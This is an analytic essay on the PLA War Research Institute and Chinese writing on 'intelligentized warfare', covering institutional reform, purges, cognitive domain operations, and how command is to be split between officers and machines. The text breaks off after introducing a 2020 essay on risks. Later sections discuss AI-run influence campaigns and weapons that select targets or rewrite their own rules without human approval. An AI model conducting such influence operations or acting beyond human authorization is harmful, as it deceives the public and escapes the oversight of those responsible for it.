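# The PLA Academy of Military Sciences' War Research Institute and "Intelligentized Warfare"

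## The War Research Institute and its place in the Chinese military

The War Research Institute (战争研究院) studies the theory of war and military operations at China's Academy of Military Sciences (AMS). English-language writers also call it the War Institute or the War Studies Institute. AMS is the highest research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and the institute took its present form in 2017, when the PLA reorganized the Academy. Foreign analysts follow it mainly because Chinese military writers have since been describing "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), the form of war they expect next, in which artificial intelligence and autonomous systems are central. The weight such writing deserves depends partly on who wrote it and for whom, and the PLA makes both hard to establish.

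### What the Academy does

AMS dates from 1958. Its first scholars developed a military "science" based on Marxism, and later ones studied foreign wars and armies for lessons. Joel Wuthnow, a PLA specialist at the American National Defense University, described the academy's functions in *China's "New" Academy of Military Science* (China Brief, 2019). Its main job is to write the internal guidelines, which Western militaries call doctrine, for using military forces at the tactical, operational and strategic levels. It also drafts the Chinese government's defense white papers and publishes the journal *China Military Science*. It takes its assignments from the Central Military Commission (CMC), the party body under Xi Jinping that commands the PLA, and submits its reports there.

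Most of this communication is not public. Menegazzi (2015), in *Chinese Military Think Tanks*, found that AMS and similar bodies reach China's leaders through closed meetings, internal reports and informal conversation. She also found that the great majority of the experts at these bodies are academics who work for the military and may hold their rank without any active service, although foreigners tend to assume that a Chinese major general at a conference has commanded troops.

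AMS is easy to confuse with China's National Defense University (NDU), a school for senior officers. AMS has a graduate department, but its students receive their degrees elsewhere, and teaching is secondary to research and drafting. Both institutions publish a book called *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学), so a quotation attributed to that title may come from either.

### The 2017 reorganization

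The changes at AMS were part of a larger overhaul of the PLA that Xi began in late 2015. Its operational aim was to make the PLA better at informatized warfare (信息化战争), in which the information systems that link sensors, commanders and weapons decide the outcome. This required the services to fight as one force in joint operations, such as a blockade, an amphibious landing or a campaign of precision strikes against Taiwan or another regional adversary.

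On January 11, 2016, Xi announced the end of the PLA's four general departments, which had run staff work, political work, logistics and armament. *Chairman Xi Remakes the PLA* (Saunders, Ding and colleagues, 2019) describes them as semi-independent fiefdoms with little outside oversight. The departments had owned research institutes, six of which later moved to AMS.

The CMC set up a Scientific Research Steering Committee in early 2017. The public first heard of it from a state television documentary on July 24, according to CCAS's *CHINA-LEADERSHIP*, a note from an Indian research center. The committee is probably the high-level commission that, in Wuthnow's account, set principles for reforming military research across the PLA, with AMS as the focal point.

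That July, Xi presented new flags to the leaders of AMS, NDU and the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's engineering university, and urged AMS to become a world-class research institution. The CMC also appointed Lieutenant General Yang Xuejun as the new president of AMS. Yang had run the engineering university since 2011. He holds a doctorate in engineering and was chief designer of the Tianhe-1 supercomputer.

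The Academy then took in the six institutes from the former general departments. Most did technical research:

- Military Medicine Institute
- System Engineering Institute
- National Defense S&T Innovation Institute
- Military Legal Systems Institute
- Chemical Defense Institute
- National Defense Engineering Institute

AMS consolidated its existing theory departments into two new institutes, the War Research Institute and the Military Political Work Institute. It then had eight institutes, a graduate department, and two centers, one for evaluation and one for military science information.

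AMS's grade, which sets its standing relative to other PLA organizations, fell one level in the process, from theater command leader to theater command deputy leader. NDU received the same downgrade. Because AMS continued to report to the CMC, the downgrade may have affected careers and protocol more than access.

It is harder to say which of the old departments became the War Research Institute. Wuthnow refers collectively to the departments with a more theoretical focus and names only one, the Strategic Research Department, which edited the Academy's 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*. That department most likely became part of the War Research Institute, but this is a guess based on its name, and Wuthnow does not trace it into either of the new institutes. Because this evidence does not establish any predecessor of the War Research Institute, texts that the Strategic Research Department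 wrote before 2017 are best credited to AMS as a whole.

### Joining theory to technology

At the July 2017 ceremony, Xi said the purpose of the merger was for AMS to closely integrate military theory with military science and technology. He repeated the point when he inspected the Academy in May 2018. The AMS scholar Zhao Xiaozhuo had expressed a similar idea in a 2014 essay, which praised the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz for bringing Newtonian physics into military doctrine with the concept of a "center of gravity". Zhao also admired how the US military incorporates new technology into its doctrine, a task that falls mainly to the Army's Training and Doctrine Command.

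The PLA had nothing comparable. The people who drafted its regulations had little if any contact with the military's own engineers, and even less with civilian ones. Wuthnow sees the effect in the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*, which says almost nothing about artificial intelligence, robotics or big data. It briefly mentions quantum computing as part of a worldwide revolution in military affairs, but doesn't consider how the PLA might use it. Wuthnow acknowledges that some of these technologies were then too new for anyone to know their military uses.

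His argument about the reform depends on this gap. The technical institutes were already innovating before they joined AMS and would have continued under any parent. AMS also hired 120 new researchers in 2017 through a program for young civilian technical experts, and signed up partners such as Guangzhou University for work on robotics, but other parts of the PLA could recruit civilians too. The merger itself could help doctrine writers understand the technology and technical researchers develop what the doctrine required.

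Contacts at AMS suggested to Wuthnow that by January 2019, a year and a half after the reorganization, scholars had made little progress toward a collaborative culture and still worked largely in their own communities, at various sites in and outside Beijing. The Chinese military press readily praised the Academy's output but offered few examples of institutes working together. This evidence is informal, comes from early in a large merger, and is now almost eight years old. Wuthnow proposed better indicators for later observers, including whether the institutes move physically closer and whether experts from different institutes publish together.

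PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, was still publishing on this theme in 2026. *加速推进科研范式转型* (2026) ("Accelerate the transformation of the research paradigm") calls for military research to move from presets based on experience to methods that combine data and AI. *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* (2026) ("Intelligent technology empowers the conversion and use of military theory"), published in November, argues for using AI to develop military theory and put it into practice. These continued appeals suggest that the change is incomplete, but they address military researchers in general and are weak evidence of how far AMS itself has come.

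### The joint operations laboratory

The War Research Institute's own best-documented product is its Joint Operations Lab Center (联合作战实验中心). In January 2018, *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, praised the center for developing, within a few months, new models for simulating joint campaigns in computer-assisted wargames. In these wargames, players on opposing sides make the decisions of commanders, and software calculates the results, such as which ships get through, what a missile salvo destroys, and how long supplies last. The designers can then change a weapon or a plan and run the campaign again.

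The PLA has a particular reason to want such a tool. Kania (2019), in *中共的人工智慧兵棋推演*, the Taiwanese translation of an article on PLA wargaming, notes that China has fought no war since its conflict with Vietnam in 1979 and that only a few serving generals have seen combat. Peacekeeping and anti-piracy escort missions give some experience, but not of a war that escalates. A simulated campaign is one of the few ways a doctrine writer at AMS can test an idea before it reaches the troops.

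The quality of the tests is hard to judge. The account of the laboratory comes from official media, which were celebrating the reform at the time, and it does not describe the models' assumptions or any check against real operations. A simulation's results depend on what its designers assume about how forces behave under fire, and the PLA has little recent data of its own on that subject. Even so, the laboratory is a concrete example of the institute doing what Xi had asked for, since it gave theorists computer modeling tools.

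### From strategic guidelines to newspaper essays

PLA texts vary greatly in how binding they are, and the most binding are the least public. The military strategic guidelines, China's formal military strategy, rank highest. The CMC sets them and does not publish them in full. Doctrinal regulations, which turn strategy into rules for commanders, come next. Writing them is the Academy's core work, but outsiders seldom see them, and Wuthnow expected the PLA's "6th generation" of regulations to be classified as well.

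The PLA's official dictionary of military terms, the *Junyu* (军语), governs how the force uses those terms. A new edition came out in 2026. An entry shows that the PLA has settled on a term's meaning, but not that it has decided to buy or do anything. Textbooks and teaching works, including both series of *Science of Military Strategy*, set out what officers should learn. Commanders may draw on them but do not have to follow them.

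Journal articles are less authoritative still. In *China Military Science* and similar periodicals, a scholar can argue for an idea that the PLA has not adopted and may never adopt. Newspaper essays have no binding force. A recent example is Zhang Xicheng (2026), *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to be first on the intelligentized track"), which appeared in *PLA Daily* on November 25. Zhang compares preparing for intelligentized war to an exam question that the PLA must answer before its rivals do. The essay is mostly exhortation, but it includes the useful criticism that some units have received new equipment and still plan and command by old habits. The byline doesn't name Zhang's unit, so there is no basis for attributing the essay to the War Research Institute or to AMS.

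Defense white papers are outside this order. They state official policy to the public at home and abroad, but they do not give instructions to military units.

The Academy's role in several of these is well established. It drafts doctrine and white papers, edits one series of *Science of Military Strategy* and runs its own journal. Less is documented about the War Research Institute alone. It very probably drafts regulations, since it absorbed theory departments and the Academy's main task is doctrine, but classified regulations have no public byline. Outsiders can therefore most securely link its staff to signed articles and essays, and only when the byline names the institute.

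### Leadership, purges and missing figures

Public listings still name Yang Xuejun, now a full general, as president of AMS and General Ling Huanxin as its political commissar, the officer responsible for party control. In 2026 such listings are poor evidence of who holds these posts, because Xi has been purging senior officers since about 2023, and officers often disappear from view many months before any announcement.

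*The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022. It lists another 65 as missing or potentially purged because they had missed important meetings they would be expected to attend. Of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or were promoted to that rank later, 41 were in one of these two groups. The affected institutions include military academies.

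The same researchers identified three full generals whom Xi could immediately promote to the CMC, not counting Zhang Shengmin, who already sat on it. Yang, a full general since December 2019, is not among them. He may have been purged, or he may have been left out because he is approaching retirement or because he spent his career on supercomputers instead of in command. It is therefore unclear whether the purges have reached the top of AMS.

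Less is known about the War Research Institute, and no dependable public record shows who heads it now. Lin and colleagues left out everyone below lieutenant general because too little information exists about the lower ranks, so they could easily have missed the removal of an institute director.

The purges have certainly reached the Central Military Commission (CMC), which assigns the Academy its work and receives its reports. On August 28, 2026, China removed Zhang Youxia, Xi's senior deputy on the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department, from the state commission. That left two active members of the original seven, one of them Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The party expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu on September 21, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).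 The only serving officer left on the commission was Zhang Shengmin, who has little operational experience. The effect on the Academy's work is not visible from outside.

The War Research Institute has no reliable public headcount and no public budget, and figures on staff and funding for the Academy as a whole are scarce. A 2002 estimate put the Academy at about 500 researchers, long before the six institutes joined it. In May 2018 *PLA Daily* reported that the Academy had more than 3,300 research tasks under way, had newly recruited 20 academicians (members of China's most senior scientific bodies) and had sent over 100 high-end reports to higher authorities. Those numbers cover the whole Academy, including its medical and chemical defense researchers, and they measure activity more than quality.

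## What "intelligentized warfare" means

China's armed forces adopted the term before they had agreed on what it covers. The July 2019 defense white paper gave it half a sentence, after stating that war was moving toward its informatized form: "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon". The 2015 white paper had mentioned only informatized war. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, noted in *New Tech, New Concepts* (2022) that the government had offered no official definition. He traces the concept to the strategist Pang Hongliang, who proposed it in 2004, when few Chinese theorists were interested, and he treats the 2019 white paper as the official adoption of Pang's theory. This overstates what the white paper did, since it adopted the expectation that such a war would come but did not specify what the war would involve.

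The definitions in circulation come from individual military academics, many of them at NDU. Iida, a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, collected several in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022). Li Shijiang and two co-authors at NDU's Joint Operations College defined intelligentized warfare in 2018 as a form of war based mainly on AI technologies and methods. Li Minghai, of NDU's National Security College, gave a stricter definition, in which forces connected by an "internet of things" use intelligent weapons, and tactics designed for them, on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains.

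### How it differs from informatized war

In informatized war, people still interpret what the sensors detect and decide what to do. Machines would take over much of the interpreting and some of the deciding in intelligentized war. A contributor to *PLA Daily* in February 2020 summed up the change as a move from having people in the loop to having data in the loop. The loop is the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that a force repeats throughout a battle. The writer gave the example of reconnaissance, where people still do most of the data cleaning and pattern recognition. Machines would do that work with people assisting, so the two sides would compete first for control of data.

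Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) described what intelligentized warfare would mean for a commander in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding the change in modes of cognition in intelligentized war"), published in *PLA Daily* on November 24. Commanders used to piece together a picture from scarce intelligence, but they would now have far too much of it, and algorithms would strip out the noise and rank what remains. Because the best plan keeps changing as the enemy reacts, the commander would pick a workable plan from a list with estimated odds and costs instead of searching for the best one. If an attack knocked out the command post, units that shared the same picture could carry on.

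Zhang and Meng contrast intelligentized war with "traditional" war, though, and informatized war had already replaced scarce intelligence with plentiful data. The PLA has therefore been pursuing part of this change for decades.

This overlap is the main reason Chinese writers disagree about whether intelligentized war is a new form of war. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College wrote in 2018 that intelligentized war had once been a subtype of informatized war, next to "digital" and "networked" war, and had become its highest form. Wang Li, at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, also stressed that it builds on informatization. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering took a middle view. He argued that AI is a kind of information technology, so the new warfare is informatized warfare at a higher level, but that AI might still change war as deeply as mechanization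 or nuclear weapons did. Iida considers this the position most PLA writers could agree on.

The civilian scholars Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) made the best case against treating intelligentized warfare as a separate form of war in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The impact of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance"). They regard current AI as a tool that processes data according to explicit rules. They argue that it makes individual units more capable and drones cheaper, lets campaign and tactical forces work as decentralized networks, and speeds up the decision cycle, all of which improve what an informatized force already does. They therefore expect "informatized war based on intelligent units", which remains within the old category. Their premise is the weak point, because neural networks learn patterns that nobody wrote down as rules, and the systems of 2026 do far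 more than those of 2020.

### Modernization and the mere use of AI

"Intelligentization" (智能化) on its own usually refers to a modernization program in which the PLA buys intelligent equipment, trains people to use it and integrates it with its existing mechanized and informatized forces. The PLA can do this whether or not intelligentized war has arrived. Chai and Hsieh (2024), two researchers at a Taiwanese defense institute, describe the program in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*. In December 2024, they still wrote that the PLA might later change its military strategic guidelines from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones.

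The PLA's official vocabulary was similarly cautious in November 2026. Kang Zizhan and Jia Qilong (2026) announced the new *Junyu* in *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向* ("New terms in the new *Junyu* reflect a clear orientation toward preparing for war"), and reported that more than 80 percent of the content had changed since 2011. The new entries include "saturation attack by unmanned swarms" and "bionic robot technology". Yet an AMS expert who helped compile the dictionary still used the older term, saying that it met the needs of joint operations under future "informatized conditions". The announcement gives only a few examples of new terms, so the dictionary may well define intelligentized warfare too.

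An army can use AI without fighting an intelligentized war. *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasping the features of the intelligentized evolution of operational systems"), by Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng (2026), explains the difference through three stages of development. In the first, a military adds AI to particular tasks, such as reconnaissance or planning, and keeps its structure. The second begins when AI use passes a critical point and the structure has to change. Command becomes flatter, units combine forces from several domains, and some systems act with partial autonomy. In the third, the whole system learns and adapts during the fighting, within rules that people set. Most known military uses of AI would belong to the first stage. Sheng, Liang and Song don't say where the critical point lies or how far the PLA has come.

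### The *Science of Military Strategy*

The strategy textbooks best show how the idea entered PLA teaching. Wuthnow listed the AMS and NDU editions in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (China Brief, 2021).

| Year | Publisher | Treatment of intelligentization |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | AMS | Predates the concept |
| 1999 | NDU | Predates the concept |
| 2001 | AMS | Predates the concept |
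| 2013 | AMS | Almost nothing on AI |
| 2015 | NDU | Base text for the next two revisions |
| 2017 | NDU | Some references |
| 2020 | NDU | A passage on "intelligentized features" and new equipment requirements for most services |

The 2013 AMS edition explains war in terms of matter, energy and information. According to Iida's summary, mechanized armies won by using matter and energy to destroy people and things. Information has since become critical, because a force that controls it can coordinate its own services and paralyze the enemy's chain of command, for instance by cyberattack. In this scheme AI would count as a better way of handling information rather than a separate element, which fits the view of some writers that intelligentized war is a late stage of informatized war. The Federation of American Scientists, which posted the Chinese text online as *China's Science of Military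 Strategy (2013)*, pointed to the edition's fuller treatment of nuclear policy, including a restated pledge of no first use, and to China's first explicit acknowledgment of "network attack forces".

The NDU books of 2017 and 2020 are revisions of the university's own 2015 text. A team under Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, then NDU's deputy commandant, coordinated them, although English-language writers sometimes credit the 2020 book to AMS. The 2020 book's central sentence on AI, in Wuthnow's translation, is that "intelligentized features of informationized local wars are becoming steadily more apparent" ("informationized" is another rendering of informatized). In this description, wars are still informatized but are acquiring intelligentized features. The postscript goes further and gives the shift from informatization to intelligentization as a reason for revising the book. The two passages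 are compatible if the main text describes the present and the postscript describes a trend.

Most of the chapters on individual services in the 2020 edition call for intelligentized capabilities. In the 2017 edition, the section on naval equipment dealt with mechanized and informatized systems. The book also says that the basic form of operations has changed from "integrated joint operations" to "multi-domain integrated joint operations", which include the cognitive domain. The other additions have little to do with AI. They cover wartime political work, strategic reconnaissance and early warning, naval operations far from home, and joint logistics, and they include a rewritten chapter on the People's Armed Police. Wuthnow did not consider the revision a fundamental rethinking of strategy.

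AMS appears to have issued no edition of the book since 2013, and in 2021 Wuthnow was unsure whether it would issue another. PLA contacts had suggested to him that there was a new division of labor, with NDU handling strategy and AMS the lower levels of war. The latest known AMS edition predates the War Research Institute, so no edition can show the institute's views on intelligentized warfare.

### A test for a new form of war

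Wang Ke, Bai Guangwei and Yuan Yi (2019) set out a more exact standard in *突出主要内容搞好战争设计* ("Focus on the main content to do war design well"), published in *PLA Daily* on June 20, 2019. They define a form of war as a historical stage characterized mainly by the technology of its principal weapons. They distinguish stages by equipment, the organization of forces and how commanders employ those forces. A qualitative change in equipment comes first and is decisive, leading to changes in organization and employment. A new form of war exists once all three have changed qualitatively, one after another.

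They recognized four forms of war so far: cold-weapon, firearm, mechanized and informatized. Recent conflicts mixed several generations, they wrote, but war was generally moving toward an advanced stage of informatized war, with increasingly obvious intelligentized features. The NDU textbook used almost the same wording a year later, so it was probably common in the PLA by then.

The test is useful because new weapons alone are not enough to meet it, but it is incomplete because the three writers don't explain how large a change must be to count as a change in kind. A year later, Jia and Wang looked at roughly the same things, found that AI was changing all of them, and still concluded that the result was informatized war.

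The 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh was an early case to try it on. In May 2021 a contributor to *PLA Daily*, in an essay on intelligentized war, used it to show how the decision cycle had shrunk:

- about three days in the Gulf War of 1991
- about three hours in Kosovo in 1999
- 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001
- 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003
- close to real time in Nagorno-Karabakh, where the same drones found targets and struck them

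That July, another contributor to *PLA Daily* described a contest between drones and defenses against them. Azerbaijan attacked Armenian air defenses and ground troops with reconnaissance drones, armed drones and one-way attack drones. Armenia responded with its own drones, mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles.

This was not an intelligentized war by the 2019 test. The drones were a real change in equipment, but people flew many of them by remote control, and both sides still relied on infantry and artillery under a conventional chain of command. The shrinking decision cycle is also weak evidence, because most of the reduction happened in wars that PLA writers class as informatized, and the last entry measures what a single drone can do rather than how quickly an army decides.

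Zhao Xiaozhuo, the AMS scholar who had praised Clausewitz in 2014, used the older categories to explain the war in Ukraine. His *Evolving Forms of War*, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes mechanized war, which relies on large platforms such as tanks and aircraft, from informatized war, which links such platforms together with cheap dual-use tools. Zhao puts drones and social media in the second group and credits Ukraine's use of them with the precision strikes that destroyed Russian equipment. This is one researcher's view from about a year into the war, but it is good evidence that an AMS scholar could study a war full of drones without calling it intelligentized.

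The PLA does not seem to have publicly assessed the 2026 US campaign against Iran. The closest thing is a November 2026 *PLA Daily* essay in which Zhang Xicheng writes that several recent conflicts have begun to show the power of intelligentization on the battlefield. Zhang does not name the conflicts, and an initial display of power is well short of a new form of war.

### Cognitive domain operations

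Li Minghai's definition included the cognitive domain, and many PLA writers treat it as a central part of future war. Cognitive domain operations (认知域作战) are attempts to change how people perceive events and what they decide to do. Chu Zhaofeng and Zhu Pengjin (2024) of the National University of Defense Technology, in *俄乌冲突中的认知域对抗* ("Confrontation in the cognitive domain in the Russia-Ukraine conflict"), list will, belief, emotion and psychology as the direct targets. They say the intended results range from bad decisions and low morale to social disorder and the fall of a government.

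Chu and Zhu describe the method using Ukraine as their case. Each side produces selected information in bulk and spreads it through the channels it controls. People then see the same claim in several places inside their own online circles and take the repetition for confirmation. Emotional material and appeals to shared values make the claim stick, and an international authority lends it legitimacy. Chu and Zhu argue that the West did this better than Russia, weakening Russian support for the war and constraining leaders in Moscow. It is hard to know how much of that effect came from messaging, because casualties and sanctions affected the same people. Chu and Zhu were also making a case for China to build up its own cognitive attack and defense.

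The idea is partly American in origin. Naganuma (2025), in *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴* ("Characteristics of the cognitive domain operations envisaged by the PLA"), traces the term to US work on command and control and on network-centric warfare since the 1990s. A *PLA Daily* essay of August 2003 introduced it to the Chinese discussion and divided cognitive superiority into perception, knowledge, psychology and decision-making. "Cognition" still has two uses. Zhang and Meng use it for a commander's own understanding of the battlefield, while Chu and Zhu write about attacking other people's.

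Cognitive domain operations overlap with older PLA concepts. Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) told a US congressional commission that the PLA used to place online influence under "public opinion warfare". From the late 2010s it increasingly used cognitive domain operations as the main concept, and it came to see war as taking place in physical, information and cognitive domains. Naganuma also reports a comparison by researchers working with NATO and Johns Hopkins University, in which psychological warfare pursues limited military targets, information warfare controls the flow of information, and cognitive warfare tries to change how a whole society processes information. PLA writers distinguish these terms less clearly. Some treat psychological and cognitive space as the same thing, and Naganuma found no authoritative Chinese standard for the terms. The newer concept differs most clearly from the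 older ones in that it applies in peacetime as well as war and ideally makes fighting unnecessary.

AI would make such operations cheaper and more personal. Kania's *Minds at War* (2020) found PLA interest in deepfakes and in software agents that "guide" public opinion. Zhang and Meng mention that algorithms could extract an opposing commander's habits from large amounts of communications data. They present this as a way to understand the enemy, but it would also help to deceive that commander. In *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that PLA writers discuss using AI to ruin a government's image and divide its society, and judged that this might already be possible. Naganuma expects defense to become much harder if generative AI removes the PLA's difficulty with foreign languages. Fluent text in most major languages is now easy to produce, but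 it is harder to know whether it persuades anyone.

PLA authors also worry about foreign use of the same tools. In a 2023 *PLA Daily* essay translated by ChinaTalk, Mao Weihao, who teaches at the Army Command College, implied that the United States would use its lead in language models for cognitive warfare against others.

Pang's version is the most extreme. Takagi recounts a scenario from one of Pang's books in which a tiny unmanned device, perhaps disguised as a small animal, enters a president's or commander's room. It threatens the target or the target's family and projects demands as text, voice or images. Meanwhile, fake news prepares the public to accept the policy change. Takagi acknowledges that this is not an official plan, and it is closer to science fiction than to anything in the textbooks.

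### What the Academy and the institute contributed

NDU provided the two definitions at the start of this section and the textbooks that teach the idea to senior officers. Writers at army and navy colleges and in the defense industry contributed much of the debate over whether intelligentized war is new. The Academy played a smaller part, with its experts working on the *Junyu* and Zhao writing on Ukraine.

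Some of the boldest claims about the brain also came from AMS. Major General He Fuchu, a vice president of the Academy who had previously run its medical academy, wrote that war would spread from the physical and information domains to a "domain of consciousness", with the human brain as a new combat space. Kania quotes his forecast of weapons that interfere with and control people's consciousness. She also quotes Wu Haitao, an AMS researcher, on "brain networking", the linking of brains through machine interfaces. Wu conceded that the technology was far from mature, but was confident that such networks would overtake both existing information technology and weak AI, and might one day let soldiers fight through a shared brain-to-brain system. Neither man offered a way to test these predictions. He Fuchu's background was in genomics and bioinformatics, so these ideas more likely came from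 the technical side of the Academy than from the War Research Institute.

The 2019 test may also have come from AMS. *PLA Daily* printed no affiliations for the test's three authors, but Iida attributes an April 2019 essay on command to AMS and names its lead author as "Yuan Yun", who is very likely Yuan Yi. The Japanese form of the character for Yi is read "Yun" in Chinese, and Iida's "Yuan Yun" wrote another essay that year with Bai Guangwei, Yuan Yi's co-author on the test. The War Research Institute studies the theory of war, so Yuan could plausibly have worked there, but no byline or secondary source places him or any other writer named here in the institute.

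## Autonomous weapons, human command and the risks of military AI

Most PLA writers who expect intelligentized war also expect officers and machines to share the work of command. They often call this human-machine collaborative decision-making (人机协同决策), in which each does what it does better. Iida found that Chinese authors also wrote of "joint" and "mixed" decisions, and took the varying terms as a sign that they had not agreed on how to divide the work.

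### Dividing the work of command

The case for sharing command work between people and machines starts from the limits of the human brain. In 2019 Dong Jianmin argued in *China National Defense Daily* that no commander can absorb all the data a modern battle produces, so a commander who decides alone will decide too late. Li Minghai of NDU added that machines are fast, precise and tireless, while people are more creative and flexible. On this view, machines should process the data and people should make the high-level decisions that require some artistry.

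In their essay of November 24, 2026, Zhang and Meng sum this up as "the human brain judges quality and the machine measures quantity" (人脑定性、机器定量). They write that algorithms correlate electromagnetic and network data within seconds or even milliseconds, producing a picture of the battlefield that no brain could produce alone. This frees the commander to make strategic judgements, weigh values and think creatively. The commander can also give the system a first hunch to analyze, and it may return advice that contradicts the hunch or a plan the commander had never considered. *PLA Daily* printed no affiliation for either writer.

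The April 2019 essay that Iida attributes to AMS, with Yuan Yi as its probable lead author, instead divided the work between people and AI by level of command. It proposed giving AI the central role in tactical decisions, including choosing targets and permitting attacks, because people react too slowly for air, missile or network defense. At the campaign level, AI would receive part of the authority over planning, assigning tasks, selecting targets and allocating resources. At the strategic level, people would keep control of personnel, of when combat starts and ends, and of weapons that can cause mass casualties.

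Suppose that a drone detects what may be a mobile missile launcher during a war that China's leaders have already ordered. Neither essay works through such a case, but together they imply roughly this sequence:

| Step | Machine | Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Collects and combines data, removes noise | Assists |
| Identifying the launcher | Finds patterns and rates the reliability of the data | Judges what the finding means for the campaign |
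| Choosing a response | Lists options with estimated odds and costs | Picks a workable option |
| Assigning a weapon | Does part of the allocation | Keeps the rest |
| Permission to fire | Gives it in fast tactical combat | Takes direct command in exceptional cases |
| After the strike | Updates the battlefield picture and its own model | Decides when combat ends |

The exceptional cases in the AMS essay are operations with high political sensitivity, special objectives or a complex environment. Almost any strike in a war over Taiwan would meet at least one of these conditions, so an officer might have to approve most strikes. Someone also has to recognize the exception in time, which uses up some of the seconds that automation was supposed to save. Target selection appears at both the tactical and the campaign level, so the decision to target the same launcher could be left to the machine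 or shared, depending on how the PLA classified the operation.

A different weakness of the formula about quality and quantity is that an algorithm has already filtered out some data as noise by the time the officer judges the launcher. If it removed evidence that the vehicle was a civilian truck, the officer would be judging from a false picture. Zhang and Meng do not discuss this kind of error.

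### Swarms, mixed teams and defenses against drones

In 2018, Li Fenglei and colleagues at the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned weapons maker, described "machine-led warfare". Unmanned systems would do the tactical fighting at the front, while people would decide strategy and command the campaign from the rear. Networks would have to link the dispersed machines, and Li's group expected the side with the better algorithms to win.

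Swarms receive the most attention. In the descriptions Iida collected, dozens to thousands of cheap drones use a common algorithm to organize themselves and communicate. Some scout, some jam, some attack and some assess the damage, so the swarm can continue after losing some of its drones. One *PLA Daily* contributor considered swarms cheaper than air-to-ground missiles and better at penetrating defenses. Their effectiveness depends largely on whether the drones can stay in contact under jamming and whether cheap airframes can carry enough fuel and explosive to reach and damage well-protected targets.

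Other roles keep drones close to crewed forces. At sea, they could scout ahead of early-warning aircraft, whose loss would badly damage a commander's view of the battle. They could also jam enemy sensors, act as decoys, relay communications and help guide long-range missiles. A 2020 *PLA Daily* article proposed very small drones for spying inside enemy command posts and for assassinations, which it called simple, accurate and economical.

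Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong (2021) were more restrained in their July *PLA Daily* essay, which covered the drone war in Nagorno-Karabakh. They considered unmanned warfare to be at a fairly low stage of development and expected teams of crewed and uncrewed systems to remain the most effective option for a long time. They also gave defense equal weight. A defender can use lasers, high-power microwaves and jamming, attack the mother ships and network nodes a swarm depends on, or send up its own swarm. They cited Iran's 2011 capture of an American RQ-170 stealth drone as an example of electronic defense.

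Yang and Gao thought the attacker had a cost advantage, and compared a Predator drone at about $3 million with an F-22 fighter at about $123 million. The two aircraft do different jobs, so the comparison shows little. Their better point is that a defender often can't tell where a drone attack will come from or what it is meant to do, and so must keep radars, interceptors and electronic warfare units ready for every possibility. The newspaper gave no affiliation for either of them.

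Some writers still expected people to fight at the front. In May 2020 Li Jiyong wrote in *PLA Daily* that contests between systems still end in contests between people. Li wanted infantry that could work with robots and rely on AI for planning, but also fight at close quarters, with bayonets if necessary.

### How far autonomy should go

Speed is the main argument for removing people from decisions. A machine reacts faster than an officer and the slower side tends to lose, so every step that waits for a person is a weakness. Kania popularized the term "battlefield singularity" abroad for the end point of this reasoning. Li Minghai went furthest among the writers Iida surveyed, predicting that more advanced neural networks might make even strategic decisions without human involvement. Yang and Gao expected people to do much less in the decision loop as the technology improved.

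The argument is convincing when an incoming missile leaves less time than a person needs to react. It is much weaker for a campaign lasting weeks, and weaker still for the decision to start a war, where an extra hour of thought may prevent a disaster. Officers can also set rules in advance for what a machine may attack. The AMS essay's three levels follow much the same logic, giving the machine the most authority where reaction time matters most.

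Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces defended human command on broader grounds. Wang wrote that AI is a product of human wisdom and cannot surpass human creativity or flexibility, so people will remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare". This argument depends on a forecast about technology and would no longer hold if machines became more creative than officers. The AMS authors took a stronger position, that people should have the final say on strategy even if AI improves rapidly.

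Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang also raised a practical objection from wargaming, in the same May 2020 issue of *PLA Daily* that carried Li Jiyong's essay. They complained that computer-run wargames had become less effective as people intervened less. They wanted software to calculate routine matters such as movement and energy use, and people to handle command decisions and damage. Hu seems to have doubted the tools already in use while being enthusiastic about AI in command. That January, a Hu Jianwen, probably the same person, had co-written an essay predicting a "command brain" that would fuse human and machine.

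In *智能时代如何从战争中学习战争* ("How to learn war from war in the intelligent age", November 2026), Yuan Yi, Ye Xiongbing and Qin Junfei wrote that faster weapons and command systems were approaching physical limits, and that the next contest would be over how quickly a force learns during the fighting. In their account, a fighter that had just met an enemy aircraft could share what it learned through a "combat cloud", and within minutes other fighters in combat elsewhere would have new tactics. A platform with poor communications could also revise its own operating rules and generate responses to unfamiliar threats.

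This raises a problem that the three levels of command do not solve, because an officer who approved a drone's rules at takeoff has not approved the rules it writes for itself during the flight. Yuan, Ye and Qin mention testing new software on a digital copy of the battlefield before installing it. They describe no similar check for a platform that learns on its own, even though an officer is least able to reach such a platform.

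### The risks listed in 2020

One of the more direct warnings in the Chinese military press is *管控好智能化风险* ("Managing the risks of intelligentization well"), which Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei published in *PLA Daily* on May 7, 2020. The newspaper printed no affiliation for either of them.

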